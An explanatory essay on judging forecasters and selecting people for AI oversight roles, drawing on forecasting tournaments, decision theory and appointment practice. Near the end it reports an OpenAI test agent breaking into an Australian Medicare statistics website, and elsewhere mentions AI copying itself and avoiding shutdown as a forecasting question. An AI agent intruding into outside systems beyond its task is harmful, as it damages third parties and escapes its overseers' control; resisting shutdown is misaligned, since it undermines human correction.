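Some of the best data come from a side project of Tetlock's study of political experts. Most of his questions closed within five years, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared their forecasts with the outcomes, the last of which became known in 2022. One set of questions was about whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers. The other, asked only in 1997, was about whether borders would change through secession,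 war or negotiation. Nuclear status and borders both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

The table shows average scores over all three periods. The other forecasters were also highly educated.

| Topic | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 1) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.023 |
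| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.038 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly more accurate than the others, mostly because they were better at telling which countries would go nuclear. When they gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also beat a formula whose forecast was always the actual rate of such changes in each period, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over the others.

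Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists did better because the engineering behind a bomb is well understood, whereas political scientists know less about what makes borders change. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

Everyone's accuracy fell as the forecast period got longer, and it fell about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The nuclear specialists' Brier score worsened from about 0.02 over five years to about 0.05 over 25. They were ahead at five years and kept their lead, which is some evidence that an advantage in shorter forecasts carries over to longer ones.

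The specialists' advantage survived two checks on whether it came from luck or easy questions. To test for luck, Tetlock and colleagues treated Iran as if it had also become a nuclear power, and the advantage grew slightly. The advantage also held when they counted as hard cases only the countries that went nuclear.

Still, the study was very small. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. The standardised difference of d = 0.40 between specialists and others comes from 126 comparisons, but these cover only 23 countries or groups, most of which appear six times. Only three of the countries went nuclear: India and Pakistan, within weeks of each other in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, notes that it assessed only two slow-moving topics.

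The study also compared specialists with other educated people, so it doesn't show whether someone with an excellent record on three-month questions would do well over 25 years. It does suggest that a board facing long-range questions about a well-understood subject should look for specialist knowledge as well as general forecasting skill.

### How risk adds up

Long-range forecasts require people to work out how a risk accumulates. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is:

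1 − (1 − f)^T

With a 1% risk each year, the risk over a century is about 63%. Someone who adds up the yearly risks will say 100%, and someone who averages them will say 1%.

In the study, a forecaster who thought the risk would stay constant and gave a country a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years should have given it about a 41% chance within 25. Participants raised their estimates for longer periods, but most of those who started at 10% or more did not raise them enough to match this constant-risk formula. The nuclear specialists came closest, although Tetlock and colleagues found no clear link between specialism and following the formula in statistical tests.

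A board can check this skill immediately by asking a candidate to estimate the same risk over 5, 10 and 25 years. Estimates that don't match the formula aren't always wrong, because the candidate may have a good reason to expect the risk to rise or fall.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI changes much faster than borders do. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. They earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed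 either group's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

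This is some evidence against a large gap in skill between the two groups, but 38 questions are too few to rule out a small one. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Effort may explain some of that difference, since the participants had months to work on their answers.

Both groups did badly on AI. Four questions concerned scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

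| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we score these as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' averages have a Brier score of about 0.82 and the specialists' about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

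The four outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because a language model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at other things too. This makes them weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four unrelated outcomes would be. If the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and one in 500 based on the specialists'. If they were as closely connected as possible, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%.

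The results for climate technology also make it harder to conclude that specialists have better judgement about new technology. Both groups expected too much progress, and the specialists were further off:

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

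In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. It may also have helped them in the Good Judgment Project, where most questions that offered "no change" as an answer turned out that way. An employer who needs someone to judge a fast-moving field should therefore check whether a candidate's good record comes from questions where little changed.

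### Simple rules and combined forecasts

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The "no change" rule would have failed completely on the AI questions, so the result doesn't mean that a company can replace its forecasters with that rule.

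The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the middle of the group to roughly the top 16%. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend. Tetlock and colleagues also found that averaging several forecasts helped, especially over 25 years.

The person the board appoints could therefore gain a lot from asking several people for separate estimates. But this doesn't help the board tell which candidate is the best forecaster, because the median of a group's estimates can be accurate even when nobody in the group is.

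### Accuracy now and beliefs about extinction

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose views about human extinction to trust, but it didn't.

Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views, so siding with the more accurate ones can't settle the disagreement. Forecasting skill could still be useful for judging such risks, because nobody yet knows which views about 2100 are right, and luck in the short-term scores would weaken any link between skill and beliefs.

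A follow-up project suggests that a few more years of results may not help much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the typical worried participant gave a 20% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, while the typical sceptic gave 0.12%.

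One of the best questions was whether an independent group would conclude that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

The two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen later, such as whether advanced AI would develop harmful goals and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. Forecasts that resolve within months hardly test either assumption.

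### People who grade their own AI forecasts

Since 2022, several groups have published forecasts about AI and checked them later. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI might take over most AI research during 2027 and gives figures along the way, such as company revenue and computing power.

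The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Most of the events the scenario described, such as early AI agents being impressive but unreliable, seemed to be on schedule.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. There were only 15 numerical predictions, and seven were about computing power. Weighting each prediction equally gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate the result. This is reasonable, but they had also written the scenario, and a reader can't tell whether they would have chosen the same method before seeing the results.

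In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped some predictions about test scores in mid-2025, including one for a coding test on which progress had been much slower than they expected, and some about computing power in late 2025. Dropping the test-score predictions probably raised the grade, and dropping the computing-power ones may have lowered it. They also admitted some clear misses. China's government had not combined the country's AI projects as the scenario predicted, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

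Another problem is that the graders sometimes have to estimate the outcome as well. The scenario predicted "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that they had given uplift a pace of only 17% mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the forecasters believed that uplift was 1.2 in 2025 and predicted 1.5 for 2026, but now think it was 1.05 in 2025 and is 1.25 in 2026. Measured from the old starting point, uplift rose by 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted rise of 0.3. Measured from the new one, it rose by 0.2, which is 67%. Neither figure is clearly wrong, but they would give very different impressions of the forecasters.

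By November 2026, the same group thought that one part of the scenario, the speed-up in AI progress from AI itself, was ahead of schedule. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the lead is very uncertain.

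The group changed its forecasts sharply in response. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's best human researchers before 2029. All the contributors now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Responding to the update in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance below 50%. He also thought that many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier.

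It may take until the end of 2027 or later to see whether the revision made the group's forecasts more accurate.

### Other records on AI

Some forecasts about AI have been too optimistic, and others too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions about AI developments during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected AI to reach 88% on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned.

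Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews its author's mid-January predictions for the whole of 2026. By early March, the prediction for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who answer new questions every few months. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, made in the summer of 2025, with those made in April and May 2026. Both groups had raised their expectations. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

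This fits the tournament results, but some experts on the panel were well above the median, so it doesn't show that all of them are poor forecasters. The long-term questions are also still unresolved, so an increase in expectations about 2040 shows only that people changed their minds.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions for the following year, openly acknowledges the problem of grading its own predictions. It counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. Its success rate is therefore 20% if the partly right predictions count as misses, 45% if they count as half a hit each, and 70% if they count as hits. The report publishes a reason for every verdict and doesn't edit the original wording, so readers can check the grades.

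Outsiders sometimes grade a forecaster's predictions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses predictions by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read essay on AI in 2024, and lists what would change the grades. An outside grader has less reason to be generous than the forecaster does, but still must choose which predictions to include.

All these records contain few independent questions, because test scores, revenue and the speed of research depend on how fast AI is improving. A candidate with 15 successful predictions about AI may therefore have shown good judgement about only one trend. An evaluator could learn more from questions that a general belief in fast progress doesn't help answer, such as which of two methods will work better or which regulator will act first.

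### What a decision needs besides a probability

Even an excellent forecaster may be a poor decision-maker. Suppose an engineer tells the head of a water authority that a dam has a 2% chance of failing this year.

The head first needs good options. She could repair the dam, lower the reservoir, or set up a warning system for the town below, and there may be a cheaper solution that nobody has suggested yet. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the questions, so a forecaster never has to notice that an important one is missing.

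She also has to decide what matters most. A lower reservoir makes people in the town safer but leaves farmers short of water. Two people who agree on the 2% can still disagree about whether the farmers should bear that shortage, and the authority can't use accuracy scores to determine which of them is right.

Timing makes the decision harder. Another month of inspections would give a better estimate, but heavy rain may arrive in two weeks. A forecaster can correct a rough probability the next day, but if the head empties the reservoir and then changes her mind, she may have to wait until next year for it to refill.

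Finally, she has to be willing to act. If she lowers the reservoir, the farmers will certainly lose money, and nobody may ever know whether the dam would have failed. Because of outcome bias, many people will think she made a mistake if nothing happens. Someone may know that lowering the reservoir is right and still keep it full to avoid criticism.

### When a worse forecast leads to a better decision

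The dam also shows why accuracy scores can be a poor guide to the cost of an error. Suppose a failure would cost $500 million, while lowering the reservoir would cost $5 million and remove the danger. If cost is all that matters, the authority should act whenever the probability of failure is above:

$5 million / $500 million = 1%

The true probability is 2%, but one adviser says 20% and another says 0.2%. The first adviser's error adds (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0324 to her expected Brier score, and the second's adds (0.002 − 0.02)² = 0.000324. By this measure, the first adviser's error is 100 times as bad. Yet her estimate leads the authority to make the right decision and lower the reservoir, which costs $5 million and avoids an expected loss of $10 million. The second adviser's estimate leads it to do nothing.

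If lowering the reservoir cost $50 million, the authority should act only if the risk were above 10%. The first adviser would then persuade it to spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, and the second would give the better advice. So an employer can't simply prefer people who exaggerate risks.

Sometimes a large disagreement about probability doesn't affect which policy is best. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Someone who agrees has little reason to spend years finding out which estimate is more accurate, and can work on choosing a good policy instead.

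Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different rule, logarithmic scoring, for catastrophes. It gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, someone who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, and someone who gave it 10% gets 2.3. Their Brier scores would be much closer together, at 0.98 and 0.81. Under logarithmic scoring, the first adviser's expected error would be about five times the second's, instead of 100 times. The second adviser would still rank higher, because no rule based only on probabilities can account for the cost of the reservoir.

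### Whether better forecasters make better decisions

There is little direct evidence on whether skill at short forecasts carries over to rare, high-stakes decisions. No study seems to have followed tournament forecasters into senior jobs and scored the decisions they made there.

Laboratory tests suggest that good forecasters have some of the skills needed to make decisions. In a 2017 paper on whether good judgement is general, Mellers and colleagues tested whether superforecasters, other forecasters and undergraduates made logical and consistent judgements. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups, and often better. This makes it less likely that their skill is limited to geopolitical questions, but none of the tasks made them responsible for a choice with serious consequences.

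In a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff, adults who scored higher on tests of decision-making reported fewer bad outcomes in their own lives, even after the researchers allowed for general mental ability. The tests covered skills such as ignoring money already spent and judging how much one knows, the second of which is close to calibration. However, the participants reported their own outcomes, and most of these were much less serious than a dam failure.

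Mari Tanaka, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues matched about 25 years of Japanese companies' forecasts of economic growth with the companies' accounts. Companies that expected the economy to grow more tended to hire and invest more, and those whose forecasts were further off, whether too high or too low, tended to be less profitable. Bad forecasts could therefore have led to bad decisions, but well-run companies may also be better at both forecasting and making money. The study can't show how much of the difference in profits was due to any one executive.

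On this evidence, a board has reason to count accurate forecasts in a candidate's favour, but it should look separately at how she chose between options and whether she acted in time.

### The wrong lesson from near misses

Experience of rare dangers can make people's decisions worse if they keep escaping harm by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to evaluate a space mission manager whose decision led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented disaster. People judged the manager much more favourably after a near miss than after a failure, although the decision was the same. In other experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't, because the danger felt smaller to them.

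Before the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on many shuttle flights, and the shuttles had returned safely. Managers came to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

A near miss should usually make people more worried. Suppose a spacecraft's design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Sound designs have a near miss on 2% of flights, and flawed ones on 20%. After one flight with a near miss, the probability that the design is flawed is:

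0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%

A manager who records a flight as a success and forgets the near miss will become slightly more confident in the design. If this happens on many flights, she will have a long and apparently excellent record by the time an accident happens.

Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that people don't always draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. People who think "the storm missed us" tend to prepare less for the next one, while those who think "the storm almost hit us" tend to prepare more. The way a candidate describes a past escape may therefore reveal something about how she would treat the next danger.

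Accuracy scores can also reward people for ignoring near misses. In 1997, Tetlock asked his forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists gave this an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, though a forecast of 0% would have scored best. People who thought the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war fewer times during the Cold War also scored better.

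We can't tell from this one outcome whether the specialists understood the risk better. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear attack. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others.

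## Choosing the people who steer AI decisions

An executive at an AI company may have to judge whether a new model will pass a security test, and later whether the company should release it. She will know within days if she was right about the test, but she may never know whether the release was a good decision, because nobody can see what would have happened if she had waited. The evidence on forecasting therefore applies much better to her judgement about the test than to her judgement about the release.

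Some company boards have a committee that oversees safety. Anthropic's consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's directors. Governments appoint officials and expert panels. Outside auditors may also gain influence. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Anthropic also plans to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess AI models from inside the company (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

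### What appointing bodies ask for

In June 2025 the European Commission invited applications for a panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The panel advises regulators on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and can formally warn them of a serious risk. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant subject or equivalent experience, as well as professional experience, "proven scientific impact" and independence from AI companies.

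Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, one of which included forecasting what AI will be able to do. They sent a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests. The Commission did not ask for scored forecasts, even from people who applied as experts on forecasting.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which established the panel, requires members who can work "diligently, accurately and objectively", but its article on selection sets no measure of accuracy. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and most members are academics. Members serve renewable two-year terms. The regulation also requires the panel's opinions to be published, except for confidential material, so an outsider could score any clear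 predictions in them before the first terms end in 2028.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. The board wanted people with thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and trajectory. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, adds that trustees should have no financial interest in the company and lists their fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

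Anthropic usually cites experience when it announces an appointment. When Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined the board in 2025, the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust praised his "impressive leadership experience", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The chair also mentioned Hastings's philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. The reason given for appointing Richard Fontaine as a trustee was Anthropic's need for someone with long experience of national security. The company's president did mention the judgement of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Central bankers say a great deal in public about growth and inflation, so an evaluator could compare his past statements with what happened.

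An understanding of AI's trajectory is the easiest to test of the qualities Anthropic wanted in its first trustees. An interviewer can ask candidates to predict what the best models will score on certain benchmarks in six months, then compare the predictions with the results. An interviewer who only asks candidates to explain where AI is heading may choose the most articulate one, even if another would predict more accurately.

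President Trump announced on social media on 4 October 2026 that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the US government's work on AI. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton spent more than two decades at a large law firm, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice. He later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) notes that he has no background in the tech industry.

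Clayton has long experience, but mostly of decisions unlike those he will now make, which doesn't rule him out. Saunders's argument about presidents suggests that Clayton needs to know enough about AI to notice when an adviser's plan depends on a weak assumption, and a tech career is only one way to learn that.

His public statements about AI are hard to score. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", a claim that no outcome could clearly prove wrong. A testable version would name a specific event, such as a Chinese company having the top model on a particular index by the end of 2027, and give it a probability. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and its members could include such forecasts in the report.

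Neither the Commission's criteria nor Anthropic's published ones include a scored record, and press reports about Clayton's appointment don't mention one. This is understandable, because a body that required one would have very few applicants. But it could ask finalists to make some forecasts and score them a few months later.

### Which decisions give feedback

How much a record can reveal depends on the decision. The numbers in this table are rough guesses for a large AI company.

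| Judgement | How often | When the outcome is known | What a record can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model will pass a particular test | Dozens of times a year | Within days or weeks | Accuracy and calibration |
| How many incidents of a certain kind will happen | Dozens of times a year, if split by type and month | Within weeks or months | Accuracy, if people keep looking equally hard for incidents |
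| Whether to release a model or pause its training | A few times a year | After months, and only for the option chosen | Very little |
| Whether a policy will prevent a catastrophe | Hardly ever | Perhaps after decades | Nothing usable |

Feedback about incidents is quick only if someone is looking for them. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back over billions of test and training runs. An executive who had predicted no such incidents for June could have seemed right for almost two months. Her forecasts would also look more accurate if she cut the budget for finding incidents, so someone else should count them.

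Release decisions are too rare to score by their results. Suppose one executive's releases lead to a serious incident 10% of the time and another's 5% of the time. A board would need about 430 releases from each to detect this difference with the usual 80% power, which would take more than a century at four releases a year each. The board also has the same problem as the hiring panel, because it sees what happened after each release but never learns what the models an executive held back would have done.

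Trustees who choose directors make even fewer decisions, so they too can serve for years without finding out whether they choose well.

A record free of catastrophes is almost no evidence that someone manages catastrophic risk well. Suppose a board thinks a safety chief's policies are equally likely to leave a 1% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. After ten years without one, the probability that her policies carry the higher risk falls only from 50% to 48%, because even a 1% annual risk usually produces no catastrophe in ten years.

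A board can get some feedback on a large decision by asking for smaller predictions related to it. Before a release, it could ask the executive how likely it is that outside testers will get past the model's safeguards within two weeks, how many customers will report a certain kind of misuse in the first 90 days, and whether a competitor will release a similar model within three months. If she expects the safeguards to last and testers break them in two days, the board has learnt something about her judgement, even if no serious harm follows.

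She could still get all the small predictions right and make the wrong decision, for instance by underweighting harm to people outside the company.

### A selection procedure

A board can combine the evidence into a five-step procedure. The procedure takes about four months, so a board that needs someone sooner may have to make a temporary appointment.

The first step is a pass-or-fail test of knowledge. For a seat on a safety committee, the board could add three errors to a real report on a model's safety and ask candidates what is wrong with it. Someone who can't find any of the errors probably can't supervise the people who write such reports. In the hiring research, tests of job knowledge predicted performance far better than years of experience did. The board can require about two years in a relevant field to take the test, with exceptions for unusual careers, and ignore years of experience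 after that. It should also reject anyone with a serious conflict of interest at this stage.

Next, the remaining candidates forecast the same 60 events, all resolving within three months. Someone outside the organisation writes the questions, sets the rules for settling them and scores the forecasts. 20 questions could be about AI, 20 about laws and markets, and 20 about unrelated matters, so that one trend can't decide the result. The questions should cover situations likely to change as well as ones likely to stay the same. Superforecasters who did well on geopolitics were much too cautious about AI's test scores, and questions only about stable situations wouldn't have exposed that error.

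Candidates may revise their forecasts until each question closes, but the board needs to look at the revisions only if the scores are very close.

While the questions are open, each candidate spends half a day on a work sample in which new evidence arrives midway. The candidate reads an invented file about a model that is ready for release. The file includes the fact that four of 40 comparable models had a serious flaw that the company's own tests missed. The candidate estimates the chance that this model has such a flaw, then recommends releasing it, limiting it to a few customers or holding it back.

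After lunch, a report arrives from an outside tester who has seen the model behave suspiciously. According to the file, testers report such behaviour in 60% of flawed models and 15% of sound ones. Starting from 10%, the new probability should be:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 31%

An hour later the candidate gets a newspaper article that describes the same report in more alarming words. It contains no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 31%. Together, the report and the article show whether the candidate ignores real news or counts the same news twice. Assessors also score whether the candidate thought of an option that isn't in the file, said what would change the decision and decided before the deadline. They should agree on the scoring beforehand and mark the papers separately.

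The fourth step is a structured interview about a mistake the candidate made. Candidates bring documents from the time, so the board can check what they changed afterwards and whether they gave anything up to change it. This step should have a low weight, because nobody has shown that people who handle a past mistake well are more accurate afterwards.

The board should keep scoring the appointee's forecasts during their time in office. If the appointee gives probabilities for 15 events every quarter, the board will have 60 scored forecasts after a year and 120 after two. A few colleagues should answer the same questions, since the score means little without a comparison. The end of a term would be a natural time to review the results, which means every two years for the EU panel and every year for the Anthropic trustees. The board should also record and date the reasons for each large decision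 before anyone knows the outcome, so that later reviewers are less tempted to judge the decision by its result.

### Two invented candidates

Suppose an AI company needs someone to chair its safety committee. Ruth has spent 24 years regulating telephone networks and their cybersecurity, and Omar has spent six years testing AI models. Both pass the knowledge test. The company also has 30 of its senior staff complete the other steps, so that it can express every score in standard deviations above the staff average.

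The staff's average Brier score on the 60 questions is 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Ruth scores 0.19, and Omar scores 0.15, which is one standard deviation better than average.

Ruth does better on the work sample. She starts at 10%, rises to 30% after the tester's report and stays there when the article arrives. She recommends releasing the model to a few customers, with a review in two weeks. Omar goes from 10% to 35%, but the article raises his estimate to 50%. He does suggest a useful test that isn't in the file.

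The mistake Ruth describes is approving a network operator's emergency plan on paper. The plan failed in a storm. Minutes from the next two years show that she made operators switch off part of their network to prove that their plans worked. She delayed one approval for four months as a result, although the operator complained to her minister. Omar describes a forecast in which he badly underestimated AI progress. He raised his later forecasts, but his notes don't show that he changed how he makes them.

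If the steps measure largely separate things, the best weight for each standardised score is its correlation with later performance. The company gives the forecasts a weight of 0.45, the reliability of 60 questions when candidates differ half as much in skill as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers did. It gives the work sample 0.33, the figure from the hiring research. It can only guess a weight for the mistake, and chooses 0.15. Years of experience get no weight after the knowledge test.

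| Step | Weight | Ruth's score | Omar's score | Ruth's points | Omar's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 forecasts | 0.45 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Documented mistake | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The totals are estimates of how well each candidate would perform, so Omar should do about 0.2 standard deviations better than Ruth. With a lead this small, he would be the better choice only about 57% of the time, even if the weights are right. Across all pairs of candidates, the one with the higher total would be the better choice about 70% of the time, because most pairs have a larger gap between their totals.

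The result also assumes that skill at short forecasts correlates with the quality of a safety committee chair's decisions as strongly as one set of forecasts correlates with another, at 0.45. Nobody has tested this. If the correlation with decisions were below about 0.25, Ruth would be the stronger candidate. The company might reasonably appoint Omar to a panel that mainly advises on what models can do, and Ruth to a post where she has to act under pressure from the people affected.

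The procedure has shown where each candidate would need help in the post. A colleague could check for Omar whether a new report contains new evidence, and Ruth could ask several people for separate estimates before making her own.

### Corrections at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ruth's minutes made it fairly easy to check that she had changed her method. It is harder when a company announces that it has learnt from a mistake, because outsiders rarely see the internal papers. The Medicare breach is an exception, since the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026. The main events, in Australian time, were:

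| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare statistics website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website is vulnerable |
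| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after recording the breach before it told the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had learnt it is better to tell people early, "even with partial information".

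This could be a real correction, because Kwon described a specific mistake and a new rule that would have prevented it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) lists further changes, including immediate notice to anyone affected, more monitoring during training and a review of test runs back to November 2025. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, so the company reported something it might have been able to hide.

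A sceptic would point out that the apology came less than two weeks after Australia's prime minister had made the breaches public. The government was also considering whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether to make such reports compulsory, so an apology was useful to the company whether or not it had learnt anything. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Kwon blamed the delay partly on the novelty of the situation, but the principle of early notice is not new. Since 2018, European law has required companies to report leaks of personal data within 72 hours where feasible, and has let them send the details later. That law didn't apply here, but OpenAI's lawyers must have known the principle. Waiting for more facts also doesn't explain why the company finally wrote to a public inbox.

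OpenAI's later behaviour can show which reading is closer to the truth. For each new incident, an outsider could count the days between OpenAI's discovery and its first message to the affected organisation. If ten later notices each go out within three days of discovery, the company has changed its method, whatever its motives. The dates of its messages to the 100 organisations would already be useful evidence if OpenAI published them.

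Services Australia also had failings to correct. Its staff took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office and the main security officials heard nothing for nine days. A board considering someone from either organisation should find out what that person did. An OpenAI manager who argued in August for telling the Australians at once showed better judgement than the company did. A manager who first supported early notice in October may have learnt only what people wanted to hear.

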